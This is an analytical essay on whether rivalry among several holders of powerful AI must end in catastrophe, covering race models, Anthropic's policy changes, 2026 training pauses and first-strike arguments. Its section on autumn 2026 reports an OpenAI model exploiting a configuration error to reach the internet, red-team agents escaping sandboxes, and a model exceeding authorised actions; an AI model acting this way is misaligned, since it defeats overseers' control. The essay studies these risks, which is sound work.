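# Does AI development by many rivals necessarily end in catastrophe?

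## The claim, its terms and the present number of AI rivals

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that does nearly all cognitive work at least as well as capable humans. Several companies in the United States and China are trying to build it, and each knows that the others are trying too. Some people believe that catastrophe is inevitable if several rival companies or states each acquire very powerful AI, even if every system obeys its owner.

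Much of the worry about advanced AI concerns systems that escape their makers' control. The belief about rivals also covers systems that researchers call intent-aligned, which do what their owners want, whatever the owners' aims. An intent-aligned AI will plan an attack if the military that owns it asks for one. If the belief is right, the world would still be in danger even if engineers completely solved the control problem, because the danger would come from the number of owners.

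A world is unipolar when one actor holds the most powerful AI, and multipolar when several independent actors do. "Catastrophe" covers human extinction, permanent loss of human control, permanent tyranny, and deaths on the order of 100 million or more. These outcomes differ enough that showing rivalry leads to one does not show that it leads to the others. For example, a nuclear war could kill hundreds of millions and leave survivors who rebuild, while a permanent loss of control might kill nobody.

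### Four forms of the claim

The strong form of the claim is that multipolar AI necessarily ends in catastrophe. Critics can refute it by showing that some lasting arrangement would let several AI holders live side by side, given the technology and the way governments and firms behave, even if that outcome is unlikely. A defender has to rule out every such arrangement. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) contains five papers on the US-Chinese race, written for RAND, an American research organisation, and the University of Pennsylvania. Miles Brundage titled his "Unbridled AI Competition Invites Disaster", but he also calls for baseline standards and verification, which would be pointless if disaster were certain.

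Showing that multipolar AI could end well does not refute the claim that it *probably* ends in catastrophe. Evidence that the forces pushing toward catastrophe are weak does count against the claim, such as cases where developers kept their safeguards under pressure or armed rivals held back in a crisis. Anyone acting on the claim also needs to compare this risk with the risk under the alternatives. Someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 60 per cent with several AI holders and 70 per cent with one accepts the claim but still has reason to prefer several.

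A conditional version of the claim holds that catastrophe follows unless certain conditions are in place, such as rivals being able to check each other's promises. Evidence could show that these conditions are unnecessary, if rivals stay at peace without them, or insufficient, if catastrophe comes despite them. Defenders of this version have to name the conditions beforehand, because otherwise they can explain any period of peace by a condition they discover afterwards.

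The claim can also mean that a multipolar world may last for decades but sooner or later ends in catastrophe. If every year carries the same chance *p* of catastrophe, the chance of getting through *t* years is (1 − *p*)^*t*, which shrinks towards zero as *t* grows. With *p* at 1 per cent, the chance of getting through a century is about 37 per cent, and through three centuries about 5 per cent. Fifty years without a catastrophe would be only weak evidence against this, because even with *p* at 1 per cent they have a 61 per cent chance of happening. Evidence that *p* was falling would be stronger. If the yearly chance starts at 1 per cent and halves every ten years, the chance of never having a catastrophe is about 82 per cent. The dispute therefore depends on whether rivals learn to manage the danger faster than new technology adds to it. The multipolar period might also end peacefully,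 for instance if rivals merge their projects, and the risk from rivalry would then stop accumulating.

### Companies, states and AI systems as poles

"Several actors" can mean several companies, several states or several autonomous AI systems, and people often carry an argument about one over to another.

Companies compete for customers, staff and investment, and each is subject to a government that could order it to slow down or take it over. Unlike companies, states have armies, some have nuclear weapons, and no higher authority can hold them to a promise. Kreps and colleagues write mainly about states, and their editors generally use "stability" to mean the absence of conflict between states. The philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein write about rival AI systems that act autonomously, seek power and pursue their own goals. They ask whether the future will be shaped by one superintelligence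 (AI far more capable than the best humans in almost every field) or several, and tentatively judge several to be safer.

The number of poles depends on whether one counts companies, states or autonomous AI systems. If the US government took over every American AI laboratory and the Chinese government every Chinese one, many corporate poles would become two state poles without any change in technology. A company that runs a million copies of one model is a single pole as long as the copies obey it, but may become many if they stop. If every system obeys its owner, there are no autonomous AI poles, so an argument that rogue superintelligences would keep each other in check has little bearing on a world of obedient ones.

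### Four routes to catastrophe and the policies people draw from them

People who hold the claim offer four mechanisms for it:

- Developers who fear that a rival will overtake them cut safety and security, and one of them causes a catastrophe through an accident, a theft or a system it cannot control.
- Once several actors hold AGI, one of them attacks first, because it expects a rival's AI to become able to disarm it.
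- The means to do catastrophic harm spread to ever more holders, until they reach someone who uses them.
- Companies and governments that hand their decisions to AI outcompete those that keep humans in charge, until humans have no say left.

Cutting safety fits awkwardly with the premise that every system obeys its owner, because a hurried developer may well build one that doesn't. This mechanism therefore supports the broad claim that rivalry is dangerous better than the narrow claim that rivalry is dangerous even with obedient AI. It is also possible to doubt one mechanism and still worry about another. James Fearon, a contributor to Kreps and colleagues, doubts that AGI would make a disarming attack on a nuclear power reliable, and worries more about individuals and small groups with weapons of mass destruction.

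People who accept the claim can still disagree about what to do. They might want only one party to have AGI, such as the United States if it beats China to it, or they might want nobody to build it, or the rivals to build it together. The choice depends on whether anyone can win outright, whether the winner would use sole power decently, and whether rivals would keep an agreement. Many accelerationists, who want AI sooner and more widely spread, reject the claim itself.

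Even people who share a concern for stability disagree about whether faster AI development is safer. Sarah Kreps argues that the most dangerous time is a long, murky period before AGI in which states misjudge each other, so a faster and more open race could be safer. Brundage thinks speed makes developers cut corners.

These arguments borrow much of their vocabulary from military strategy and economics:

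| Term | Meaning |
|---|---|
| AI power | A state, company or autonomous AI system that holds AI of the most powerful kind |
| Racing | Speeding up one's own AI development chiefly to get there before a rival |
| Prisoner's dilemma | A game in which each side gains by defecting whatever the other does, yet both lose if both defect |
| Security dilemma | A situation in which steps one actor takes for its own safety make others less safe, so they respond in kind |
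| Offence-defence balance | How cheap it is to attack compared with defending against the attack |
| Second-strike capability | The ability to retaliate after absorbing a surprise attack |
| Decisive strategic advantage | A lead large enough to dominate every rival |
| Intelligence explosion | Rapid AI progress that feeds on itself because AI does the AI research |
| Pivotal act | A single drastic use of powerful AI to stop anyone else from building it |
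| Accelerationism | The view that people should build and spread AI faster because the result will be better than delay |

### How many rivals there are now

Nobody has shown that any of today's developers holds AGI, so the present can only indicate how many might reach it at about the same time. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines results from more than 50 benchmarks (standard sets of test problems) into one score per model, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Its data from June 2026 include these models:

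| Developer | Country | Model | Released (2026) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | United States | GPT-5.5 Pro | April | 161.3 |
| Anthropic | United States | Claude Fable 5 | June | 161.0 |
| Google DeepMind | United States | Gemini 3.1 Pro | February | 155.1 |
| Meta | United States | Muse Spark | April | 154.6 |
| Alibaba | China | Qwen3.7-Max | May | 153.2 |
| Z.ai | China | GLM-5.2 | June | 152.7 |
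| Moonshot | China | Kimi K2.6 | April | 151.4 |
| DeepSeek | China | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | April | 149.7 |
| xAI | United States | Grok 4.3 Beta | April | 148.9 |

The gap between the first two is far smaller than the uncertainty in either score. The last two score roughly the same as OpenAI's GPT-5, which scored 150 in August 2025. So on this measure, nine companies were within about a year of each other.

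Leads have been short since 2024. GPT-4 topped Epoch AI's index for 352 days after its release in March 2023, until Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus passed it. By June 2026 Epoch had counted 17 leading models after GPT-4, with a median of about seven weeks at the top. The longest of those leads, by OpenAI's o1, lasted 98 days. These figures are for models, and a single company's lead can last longer. OpenAI led for more than six months without a break, because o1 took over from its own o1-mini, which had led for 96 days. Epoch also counts any increase in the top score, however slight, as a change of leader, which makes leads look shorter than they were. Globaia, whose website charts the same index, counts only changes between laboratories and finds 12 since GPT-4, in a more recent count than Epoch's.

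The lead has been much steadier between countries. In an older comparison, Epoch AI found that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023 and never by less than four, so American models led throughout that period. The June 2026 scores suggest a similar gap, since Qwen3.7-Max scored about the same as Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which came out six months earlier.

The gap may have widened since then. According to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 leads a different composite, the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, with 65 points, while the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, has 47. Part of that difference may come from tests Artificial Analysis had just added, on which Chinese models do somewhat worse. The article estimates that the lag could reach nine months, because the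 US government is tightening chip controls and American firms are making it harder for others to train on their models' outputs.

Nearly all leading Chinese models are open-weight, meaning the developer publishes the numbers that training produced, so anyone with enough hardware can run the model. Epoch AI calculated that the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months from January to May 2026, compared with three months in its study of 2023 to 2025. For each day, Epoch took the best open-weight model and found the last date on which the leading model was not significantly better. The lag rises to six months if the open-weight model has to score strictly higher than the model it is catching.

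The newest figures come from Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), which puts Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind the proprietary frontier on 3 December 2026 and Amazon Ergo 177 days behind. Moonshot has released Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights, and PYMNTS's *Open Models Crowd the Top as Kimi and Mistral Match the Frontier* reports that the model beat OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on a financial research benchmark.

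The short estimates may understate how far open-weight models lag, because their developers seem to tune them harder for public tests. The models do worse on private tests, and *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, concludes that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two. If that factor applied to Epoch's four-month estimate, the real lag would be nearly eight months. Results on particular skills mostly fall in between. For example, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives a lag of about seven months for reasoning about furniture assembly.

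Barry estimates in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that GLM-5.3 is as skilled at cyberattacks as the best closed models were six to seven months earlier. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimates a slightly shorter gap of four to seven months, down from six to ten, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*. The US government's CAISI rated GLM-5.2, the predecessor of GLM-5.3, as probably the most cyber-capable open-weight model at its release, but still significantly behind the strongest closed American models.

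All of these comparisons leave out unreleased models. Epoch AI notes that the leading closed laboratories do not always release their most capable systems, so a company's true lead may be longer than its public one.

How much a lag of a few months matters depends on the mechanism. An actor that wants to dominate its rivals needs to be well ahead of them, and seven weeks is very little unless an intelligence explosion turns weeks into an enormous advantage. For the spread of dangerous abilities, a model that is good enough to do the damage is a threat even if better ones exist, so the lag only determines when everyone can have it. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* treats the lag as time for defenders to prepare. That time can be short. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working one-click attacks on six releases, at roughly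 $1,000 each. The developers had published the fixes but not yet shipped them to users.

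## How a race before AGI cuts safety

When a leading model stays ahead for only weeks, a developer that stops to check its system can fall behind one that doesn't. Developers have to decide how long to test a new model, how well to guard it against theft and how sure they need to be that it follows instructions. Every week spent on these precautions delays the model, so among equally skilled developers, the least careful is most likely to finish first. If its system then causes a catastrophe, the harm also falls on careful developers and people who took no part in the race.

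A race gives even a cautious developer a reason to cut corners on safety, because its caution protects the world only if it wins, and caution makes winning less likely. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) treats a willingness to give up some safety for a competitive advantage as part of racing. Governments can also give up safety to help their companies compete. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) warn in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that a contest between the United States and China could weaken both safety regulation and safety practice, although they don't think China is yet bent on racing to superintelligence.

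### Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this reasoning mathematically. In the model, *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team's capability *c* is drawn uniformly at random between 0 and *μ*. Each team then chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). The team with the highest score, *c* − *s*, builds its AI first. That AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. The losers' precautions make no difference, because only the winner's AI is used.

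A team gets a payoff of 1 if it builds a working AI and 0 if there is a disaster, whoever causes it. If a rival builds a working AI, the team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. At *e* = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

The number *μ* measures how much skill matters compared with risk-taking. Dropping every precaution adds 1 to a team's score. If capabilities range from 0 to 10, doing so rarely changes who wins, but if they range from 0 to 0.1, the winner depends almost entirely on how much risk each team takes.

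Armstrong and colleagues then look for the Nash equilibrium, the set of choices where no team can gain by changing only its own. Teams might reach it gradually, each reducing its precautions a little in response to the others.

The simplest case is the one in which nobody knows how capable any team is, including their own. Armstrong and colleagues thought this close to the state of AI research in 2013, when teams knew their resources but not how hard the problem was. All teams then choose the same *s*, and each wins with probability 1/*n*. Suppose one of them lowers its safety by a small amount *ε*:

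- Its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*μ*. Winning is worth *s* to it and losing is worth (1 − *e*)*s*, a difference of *es*, so it gains *ε* × *es*/*μ*.
- Its AI is more likely to cause a disaster by *ε*, which matters in the 1/*n* of cases where it would have won anyway, so it loses *ε*/*n*.

Teams keep cutting as long as the gain is larger than the loss. They stop when the two are equal:

*es*/*μ* = 1/*n*, and therefore *s* = *μ*/(*en*)

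If *μ*/(*en*) comes to more than 1, the teams choose total safety.

When each team knows only its own capability *x*, it chooses *s* = *x*/(*en* − *e* + 1), again capped at 1, so the weakest teams cut safety the most.

If everyone knows everyone's capability, how safe the leader can be depends on its advantage over the runner-up, Δ. To overtake a leader with safety *s*, the runner-up has to cut its own safety to just below *s* − Δ, which is also about the probability that its AI would work. Letting the leader win is worth (1 − *e*)*s* to the runner-up, so it gains nothing by overtaking as long as *s* − Δ is no larger than (1 − *e*)*s*. The highest safety level the leader can choose without giving the runner-up a reason to overtake is therefore Δ/*e*.

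Averaging over all the capabilities that chance might deal out gives the probability of disaster:

| What each team knows | Risk when skill matters little | Risk when skill matters more |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 1 − *μ*/(*en*), if *μ* < *en* | 0 |
| Only its own | 1 − *μn*/((*n* + 1)(*en* − *e* + 1)), if *μ* < *en* − *e* + 1 | (*en* − *e* + 1)^*n* / ((*n* + 1)*μ*^*n*) |
| Everyone's | 1 − *μ*/(*e*(*n* + 1)), if *μ* < *e* | 1 − *μ*/(*e*(*n* + 1)) + (*μ* − *e*)^(*n* + 1) / (*e*(*n* + 1)*μ*^*n*) |

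Take two teams with *e* = 1 and *μ* = 1. If they know nothing about capabilities, each chooses *s* = 1/(1 × 2) = 0.5, and the risk of disaster is 50 per cent. The formulas give the following risks for this case and for three variations on it, each of which changes one number:

| Case | Nobody's capability known | Only one's own known | Everyone's known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, *e* = 1, *μ* = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
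| Five teams instead of two | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Enmity of 0.5 instead of 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| *μ* of 2 instead of 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

Adding teams usually raises the risk, except when skill matters a great deal and teams know only their own capability. With *e* = 0.5 and *μ* = 5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 3 per cent to about 1.3 per cent. This happens because only weak teams take chances in that situation, and the best of five is seldom weak.

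Lower enmity between rivals always reduces the risk. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that rivals could reduce enmity by sharing discoveries, merging projects or agreeing on common aims.

Surprisingly, teams are safest when they know nothing about capabilities, because each must weigh the chance that it would win without cutting safety. Whether it is worse for teams to know only their own capability or everyone's depends on the model's other parameters. The danger comes from close races when teams know everyone's capability, and from races in which all of them are weak when they know only their own. Races of the second kind quickly become rare as *μ* grows.

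Nobody can measure *μ* or *e* for real companies, so these percentages aren't forecasts. But in the model, rivalry doesn't have to end badly. The teams abandon safety entirely only as *μ* approaches zero, when skill hardly matters. In several other cases, they take every precaution even though they are competing and care only about their own payoffs.

### When a small lead decides the race

Armstrong and colleagues assume that the highest score always wins, however narrow the margin. Real research involves luck. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, keep most of the model but let the weaker side win sometimes. They consider two states, each with a score *k* equal to its capability minus its safety, and set the first state's chance of winning at

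1 / (1 + exp(−*m*(*k*₁ − *k*₂)))

where *m* is what they call decisiveness. With *m* at 2, a lead of 0.1 raises a state's chance of winning from 50 to 55 per cent. With *m* at 10, the same lead raises it to 73 per cent. As *m* grows without limit, the results converge on those of Armstrong and colleagues.

Decisiveness has a large effect on safety. If the two states are equally capable and know it, the payoffs imply that each chooses a safety level of 2/(*me*), up to a maximum of 1. With *e* = 1, both states take every precaution at *m* = 2, but at *m* = 10 their safety falls to 0.2 and the risk of disaster reaches 80 per cent. Their enmity is the same in both cases, but a little extra speed gives a state a larger advantage at *m* = 10.

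Emery-Xu and colleagues also qualify the finding that knowledge is dangerous. When states learn each other's capabilities, those that find they are far apart compete less hard, while those that find they are level cut safety to get ahead. Which effect is larger depends on decisiveness. In the example they plot, with enmity at 0.9, public knowledge is more dangerous than private knowledge only when *m* is above about 6. This matters for proposals to make AI development more transparent, because openness about capabilities could make a race safer if small leads matter little, but more dangerous if they are decisive.

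They then drop the assumption that only the winner can cause a disaster. If both states run dangerous tests during the race, each one's precautions partly protect its rival, and both spend less on them. In the two-team case where the risk was 50 per cent, it rises to 75 per cent if the loser's precautions matter as much as the winner's. This version seems closer to AI development, where companies train powerful models and use them internally before anyone has won the race.

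The historical evidence for the model is suggestive. Emery-Xu and colleagues point out that American, German and Soviet physicists were still publishing important results on nuclear fission in 1939 and 1940, when estimates of the uranium needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons. By 1942 the United States could forecast how long a bomb would take, and secrecy and haste followed. The Americans went ahead with the first nuclear test although the physicist Edward Teller had feared that it might ignite the atmosphere. This is weaker evidence that haste cut safety than it seems, because Teller's colleagues had calculated before the test that such a disaster was improbable.

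The missile race of the 1950s supports the point about secrecy better. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages, and the US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead. The United States rushed to catch up. By 1961 it had 40 intercontinental missiles and learned that the Soviet Union had only four. This shows a state arming faster because of a false belief about its rival, but it is weak evidence about how many precautions the engineers skipped.

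### The assumptions that carry the results

Both models assume that a developer gives up a unit of speed for every unit of safety it adds. Some safety work doesn't fit this assumption. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *AI arms race* objects that AI systems need some safety to be effective in the real world. An AI agent that ignores its instructions is a bad product, and a company whose agents break into other people's computers can expect lawsuits. But the objection applies only to precautions that help a company win customers or avoid lawsuits. A company can sell a reliable model while leaving it poorly protected against a foreign intelligence service, since buyers wouldn't notice.

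The models also assume a finishing line. At present a company that loses the lead for two months keeps most of its customers and can regain it with its next model, so *m* is probably low. Developers who expect an intelligence explosion may disagree, and they act on their beliefs about the prize even if those beliefs are wrong.

Nobody in either model can make a binding agreement, punish cheating or pass a law. Models that let rivals bargain or wait give different results. *The IAEA Solution* describes a pact in which the lagging country agrees not to pursue one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. Under some conditions, both sides keep to the pact without outside enforcement. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a lagging country holds off using a risky technology until it catches up, provided that the rivals are only moderately hostile or that it isn't very capable.

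Relaxing these three assumptions makes a race look safer, but relaxing a fourth, that teams know exactly how much risk they run, makes it look more dangerous. AI developers have no reliable way of measuring their risk, so a company under pressure may persuade itself that its safeguards are sufficient and cut safety without deciding to.

### Why Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause

The behaviour of AI companies in 2026 gives evidence on both sides. Anthropic has had a Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary set of rules for handling catastrophic risks, since September 2023. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Anthropic originally committed to pausing development and deployment, regardless of what other companies did, if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability.

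Anthropic gave up that commitment in Version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which took effect on 24 February 2026. In the introduction, the company explains that if one developer paused while others pressed on without strong protections, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research. This is very nearly the reasoning in Armstrong and colleagues' model, and a company in the race is giving it as a reason for changing its own rules. Anthropic weakened its promise because of a situation that, by its own account, had not yet arisen but looked likely enough to prepare for.

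Anthropic replaced the pledge with commitments that depend on its competitors:

| Situation | What Anthropic commits itself to |
|---|---|
| It has, or will soon have, a model that could dramatically speed up research, and clearly no competitor is close | Delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
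| All competitors with such models can show that they contain the risk | Match or exceed their safety, and delay as needed to do so |
| A competitor adopts a better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

The promise to delay while in the lead resembles the leader's safety level of Δ/*e*, since Anthropic can be as cautious as its lead allows. The promise to match careful competitors has no counterpart in the model, because that promise rewards competitors for being careful. If several companies made such promises and could check on each other, none would have to choose between caution and keeping up. But neither promise covers the situation Anthropic considers likely, in which it has no clear lead and some competitors are careless.

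In a post explaining the change, Anthropic (2026) blames not only competition but also an anti-regulatory political climate and the difficulty of telling whether a model has crossed a danger threshold. It says that one company alone may be unable to build some of the safeguards it might need later, such as security against the most capable state hackers. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, an executive put the competitive reason more bluntly, saying that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

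A company can give up a pledge without giving up its safeguards. Anthropic promised to maintain or improve the protections against chemical and biological misuse that it introduced in May 2025, which it says came at a reasonable cost. It also set itself nonbinding public goals. By its own assessment in *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, it met one of them in October 2026, almost three months early, by building an automated system to find ways around its safeguards.

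Rivals can also copy each other's caution. Anthropic says that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar safety policies within months of its first one. This is evidence that competition doesn't always lower standards, but adopting a policy is much easier than following it when a rival is about to overtake.

### The pauses of autumn 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic both accepted delays in autumn 2026 while their rivals carried on.

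In September OpenAI stopped training its most capable models after one of them exploited a configuration error to gain limited internet access. It resumed on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. During the pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to escape its restricted research environments. Some reached the live internet through previously unknown software flaws. OpenAI repaired the flaws and tightened its monitoring. It also barred internet access while training its most advanced models, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents*. In October METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that evaluate AI safety, still found several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal systems.

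Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported in September that OpenAI had also shelved a product, GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably kept to what OpenAI had authorised it to do.

Anthropic announced its own delay on 30 November. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that it would begin pre-training, the first and largest stage of building a model, in January instead of November for its next model. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the delay will last at least six weeks. Anthropic wanted time to protect its models from theft and to make them follow human values more closely, and it moved more than 100 additional employees to safety work. Amodei said no incident or credible concern about one had prompted the decision. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced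 AI models to improve safety*, calls the step a pause in general releases, which is a broader claim than a delay in pre-training.

A six-week delay is a real sacrifice because it is nearly as long as the typical leading model has stayed on top since GPT-4. Amodei called the delay substantial, since leading American companies are often only a few months apart. Investors didn't seem to mind. Anthropic had recently gone public, and its shares rose 8 per cent, according to HuffPost Greece's *Anthropic*. But one day's trading is weak evidence of how much a longer pause would hurt the company.

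These decisions show that a company in a race can stop, but they are weaker evidence that competition is harmless. OpenAI paused after an incident, when continuing would have put the company in danger. By October it had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. Stopping under those conditions takes less restraint than giving up a lead to protect strangers. Anthropic's delay is a better test because, by Amodei's account, nothing had gone wrong. But Anthropic and OpenAI were also the two highest-scoring developers on Epoch AI's index in June, and in Armstrong and colleagues' model a leader can give up part of its advantage for safety. It would be a harder test if stopping put a company behind for good.

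Anthropic was meanwhile racing in other ways. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by the blogger thezvi, reproduces a list of complaints by the critic Nathan Calvin, including deals for $500 billion worth of computing power and heavy spending on using AI to speed up AI research. Calvin also quotes the company as saying that "you can't do safety from second place". Amodei answered with a list of costly decisions that favored safety, such as delaying a model called Mythos and filtering biological questions very strictly. Both lists can be accurate, because a company that believes safety depends on being in front will spend heavily on both racing and safety.

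Competition makes developers likely, but not certain, to cut corners on safety. A company founded on safety concerns withdrew its most demanding promise, partly because of what its rivals might do. Yet in autumn 2026 two leading companies still gave up weeks of progress. How long companies remain willing to do this depends largely on how much a short delay affects who wins. A company has room for caution while it can make up six lost weeks with its next model. In an intelligence explosion, the same delay could lose it the race, and the pressure to skip the delay would be greatest just when the systems were most dangerous. Developers could still avoid cutting corners then, but goodwill would be unreliable. They would need a way to confirm that their rivals had also slowed down, or a government able to make all of them do so.

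## Why several holders of AGI might strike first

Suppose every developer gets through the race without an accident and ends up with AI that does what its owner wants. The world could still end in disaster, as Seth Herd argues in *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* Herd works on making AI follow instructions, and he calls this outcome frighteningly likely, though not inevitable. His argument has five steps:

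1. The people in charge of AGI projects like power and prefer their own values to everyone else's, so they will build AGI that takes orders from them. Herd also thinks this is easier than building AGI with good values of its own.
2. If AI improves fairly slowly, the first holder of AGI will struggle to stop others from building it. It would have to sabotage rival projects by hacking them and then monitor the world for new ones. The attempt could fail or set off a nuclear war, and the people in charge may not dare to make it.
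3. AGI that can improve itself therefore spreads to more and more holders.
4. Any holder can tell its AGI to hide, build factories that copy themselves, and use them to become more intelligent and develop weapons until it finds one that works.
5. The first holder to do this probably wins. It may be the most vicious one, because better people hold back and hope for peace. The result could be extinction or a permanent dystopia.

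An obedient AGI offers no protection here, because the attack is what its owner ordered.

Herd compares the holders to a growing number of players in a prisoner's dilemma that they play only once. Players who meet repeatedly can deter cheating by punishing anyone who cheated in the last round, but a holder that has wiped out its rivals has left no one to punish it.

Whether the holders face a prisoner's dilemma depends on how much they value peace. In a prisoner's dilemma, each holder would gain by attacking even if it were certain that its rival never would. But suppose two holders score victory as 1, defeat as 0 and lasting peace as 0.95, and whoever strikes first wins 90 per cent of the time. A holder that is certain its rival will never attack then does better to wait, because peace scores 0.95 and striking first scores 0.9 on average.

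Fear changes the calculation. If the holder puts the chance that its rival is about to strike at *q*, waiting is worth

0.95 × (1 − *q*) + 0.1 × *q*

This falls below 0.9 once *q* passes 6 per cent. If the first striker wins only 60 per cent of the time, *q* has to pass 64 per cent. So two holders who both prefer peace can still go to war, and the more decisive a first strike is, the less suspicion it takes to start one.

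A reader of *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* pointed out that if the first attacker wins, the first holder of AGI could use the same means to stop everyone else from building it. If that is too hard, an attacker can't win for good either, because new rivals will appear. Herd answered that an attack can succeed and still be difficult, bloody and dangerous, so decent leaders may put it off until it becomes bloodier still or until the worst holder attacks. This makes the argument consistent but narrower, because attacking now has to be too daunting while there are one or two holders and attractive enough to someone once there are many.

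Herd later conceded that humanity could survive a handful of superintelligences controlled by a few governments. He doesn't think this could last indefinitely unless the AIs invent ways of cooperating that no human has thought of. He therefore holds the version of the claim in which catastrophe comes eventually.

### Tyre's conditions

Herd says little about why attackers would have the advantage, beyond remarking that it is easier to set off an explosion by surprise than to stop one. Eli Tyre, in *Unpacking the dynamics of AGI conflict*, works out what would have to be true. He asks when the only protection against a hostile superintelligence is to prevent anyone from building it. His answer is that there must be some way of fighting that meets both of these conditions:

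- Attacking is easier than defending, or a small advantage in intelligence outweighs a large disadvantage in resources.
- An attacker can develop and use the means cheaply or quietly.

Tyre explains the part about intelligence by imagining two AIs that each command a fleet of drones. One is cleverer and uses better tactics. If the other could make up for this with a few more drones, resources matter more than intelligence. If it would need a hundred times as many, intelligence matters more, and even a slightly cleverer opponent would be nearly impossible to beat.

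The condition about cost and secrecy matters because governments can enforce bans on weapons they can detect. Nuclear weapons strongly favour attack, but they require scarce uranium and are complicated to develop, so only about nine countries have them. Tyre sees little hope of enforcing a ban on an equally destructive weapon that anyone could make cheaply.

Tyre expects both conditions to hold, because the attacker chooses where to fight. A defender who is safe against ninety-nine kinds of attack might still lose to the hundredth. He adds that each new generation of AI could open up new technologies within months, so even if defence were easier than attack when AGI first arrived, that might not last.

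The strongest objection, from one of Tyre's readers, is that an attacker needs to find a weakness in the defence that decides the whole conflict. Russia could choose from many ways of attacking Ukraine and still failed to defeat it. German submarines had a large advantage over Allied shipping in the First World War, but Germany lost the war.

Tyre is unsure how to answer. He suggests that most aggressors want to take their victims' land and wealth, which rules out the most destructive methods, whereas an AGI holder might want to eliminate future competitors altogether. He also suspects that history is a misleading guide, because lopsided wars end quickly or never start, and we remember the even ones. Neither reply shows that a decisive weak spot exists. *AI Offense Defense Balance in a Multipolar World* makes such a weak spot a condition of its argument, in which a defence fails completely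 if the attacker can win in a single domain that is enough for a takeover. It concludes that the overall balance between offence and defence is uncertain.

### How the balance changes with scale

AI is likely to let both attackers and defenders do more of everything, including flying drones and searching for software flaws. *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) examines who gains when both sides increase their efforts together. In two of the cases it models, the increase favors the attacker at first and the defender later.

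One of these cases is an invasion. A defender spreads its troops along a border because it doesn't know where the attack will come, while the attacker concentrates at a few points. When both armies are small, the attacker finds thin spots and breaks through. But only so many troops can fight usefully at one point, so as both armies grow, the defender comes to have enough troops along the whole border to stop the attacker anywhere.

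The same thing happens with zero days, which are software flaws that a system's developers and users don't know about. Suppose a system has *N* flaws, the attacker finds *A* of them at random and the defender finds and fixes *D*. The attacker can then expect to hold

*A* × (*N* − *D*)/*N*

flaws that still work. With little searching, the two sides seldom find the same flaws. With a lot of searching, the defender finds nearly all of them, and a larger budget no longer helps the attacker.

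In a simple model of a missile attack on a ship, by contrast, each interceptor has a fixed chance of hitting its target, so if both sides double their missiles, twice as many get through. A defender could reverse this only by filling the air with so many interceptors that no path remained open. Garfinkel and Dafoe doubt this is possible, because the interceptors would get in each other's way.

The table shows all three models with equal effort on both sides. The invasion has ten possible points of attack, and the attacker needs twice the defender's strength at a point to break through. The software has ten flaws. Each interceptor stops its missile 90 per cent of the time, a figure chosen only for illustration.

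| Units on each side | Troops that break through | Working flaws the attacker holds | Missiles that get through |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| 3 | 1.2 | 2.1 | 0.3 |
| 5 | 0 | 2.5 | 0.5 |
| 7 | 0 | 2.1 | 0.7 |
| 10 | 0 | 0 | 1.0 |

For defence to win in the end, the defender must be able to cover every avenue of attack and stop attacks wherever its coverage is complete. Defending borders and software comes close to meeting these conditions, because a border has a limited length and a program has a limited number of flaws. Garfinkel and Dafoe think defence against drone swarms might also come close, since defending drones can hover around a target and coordinate.

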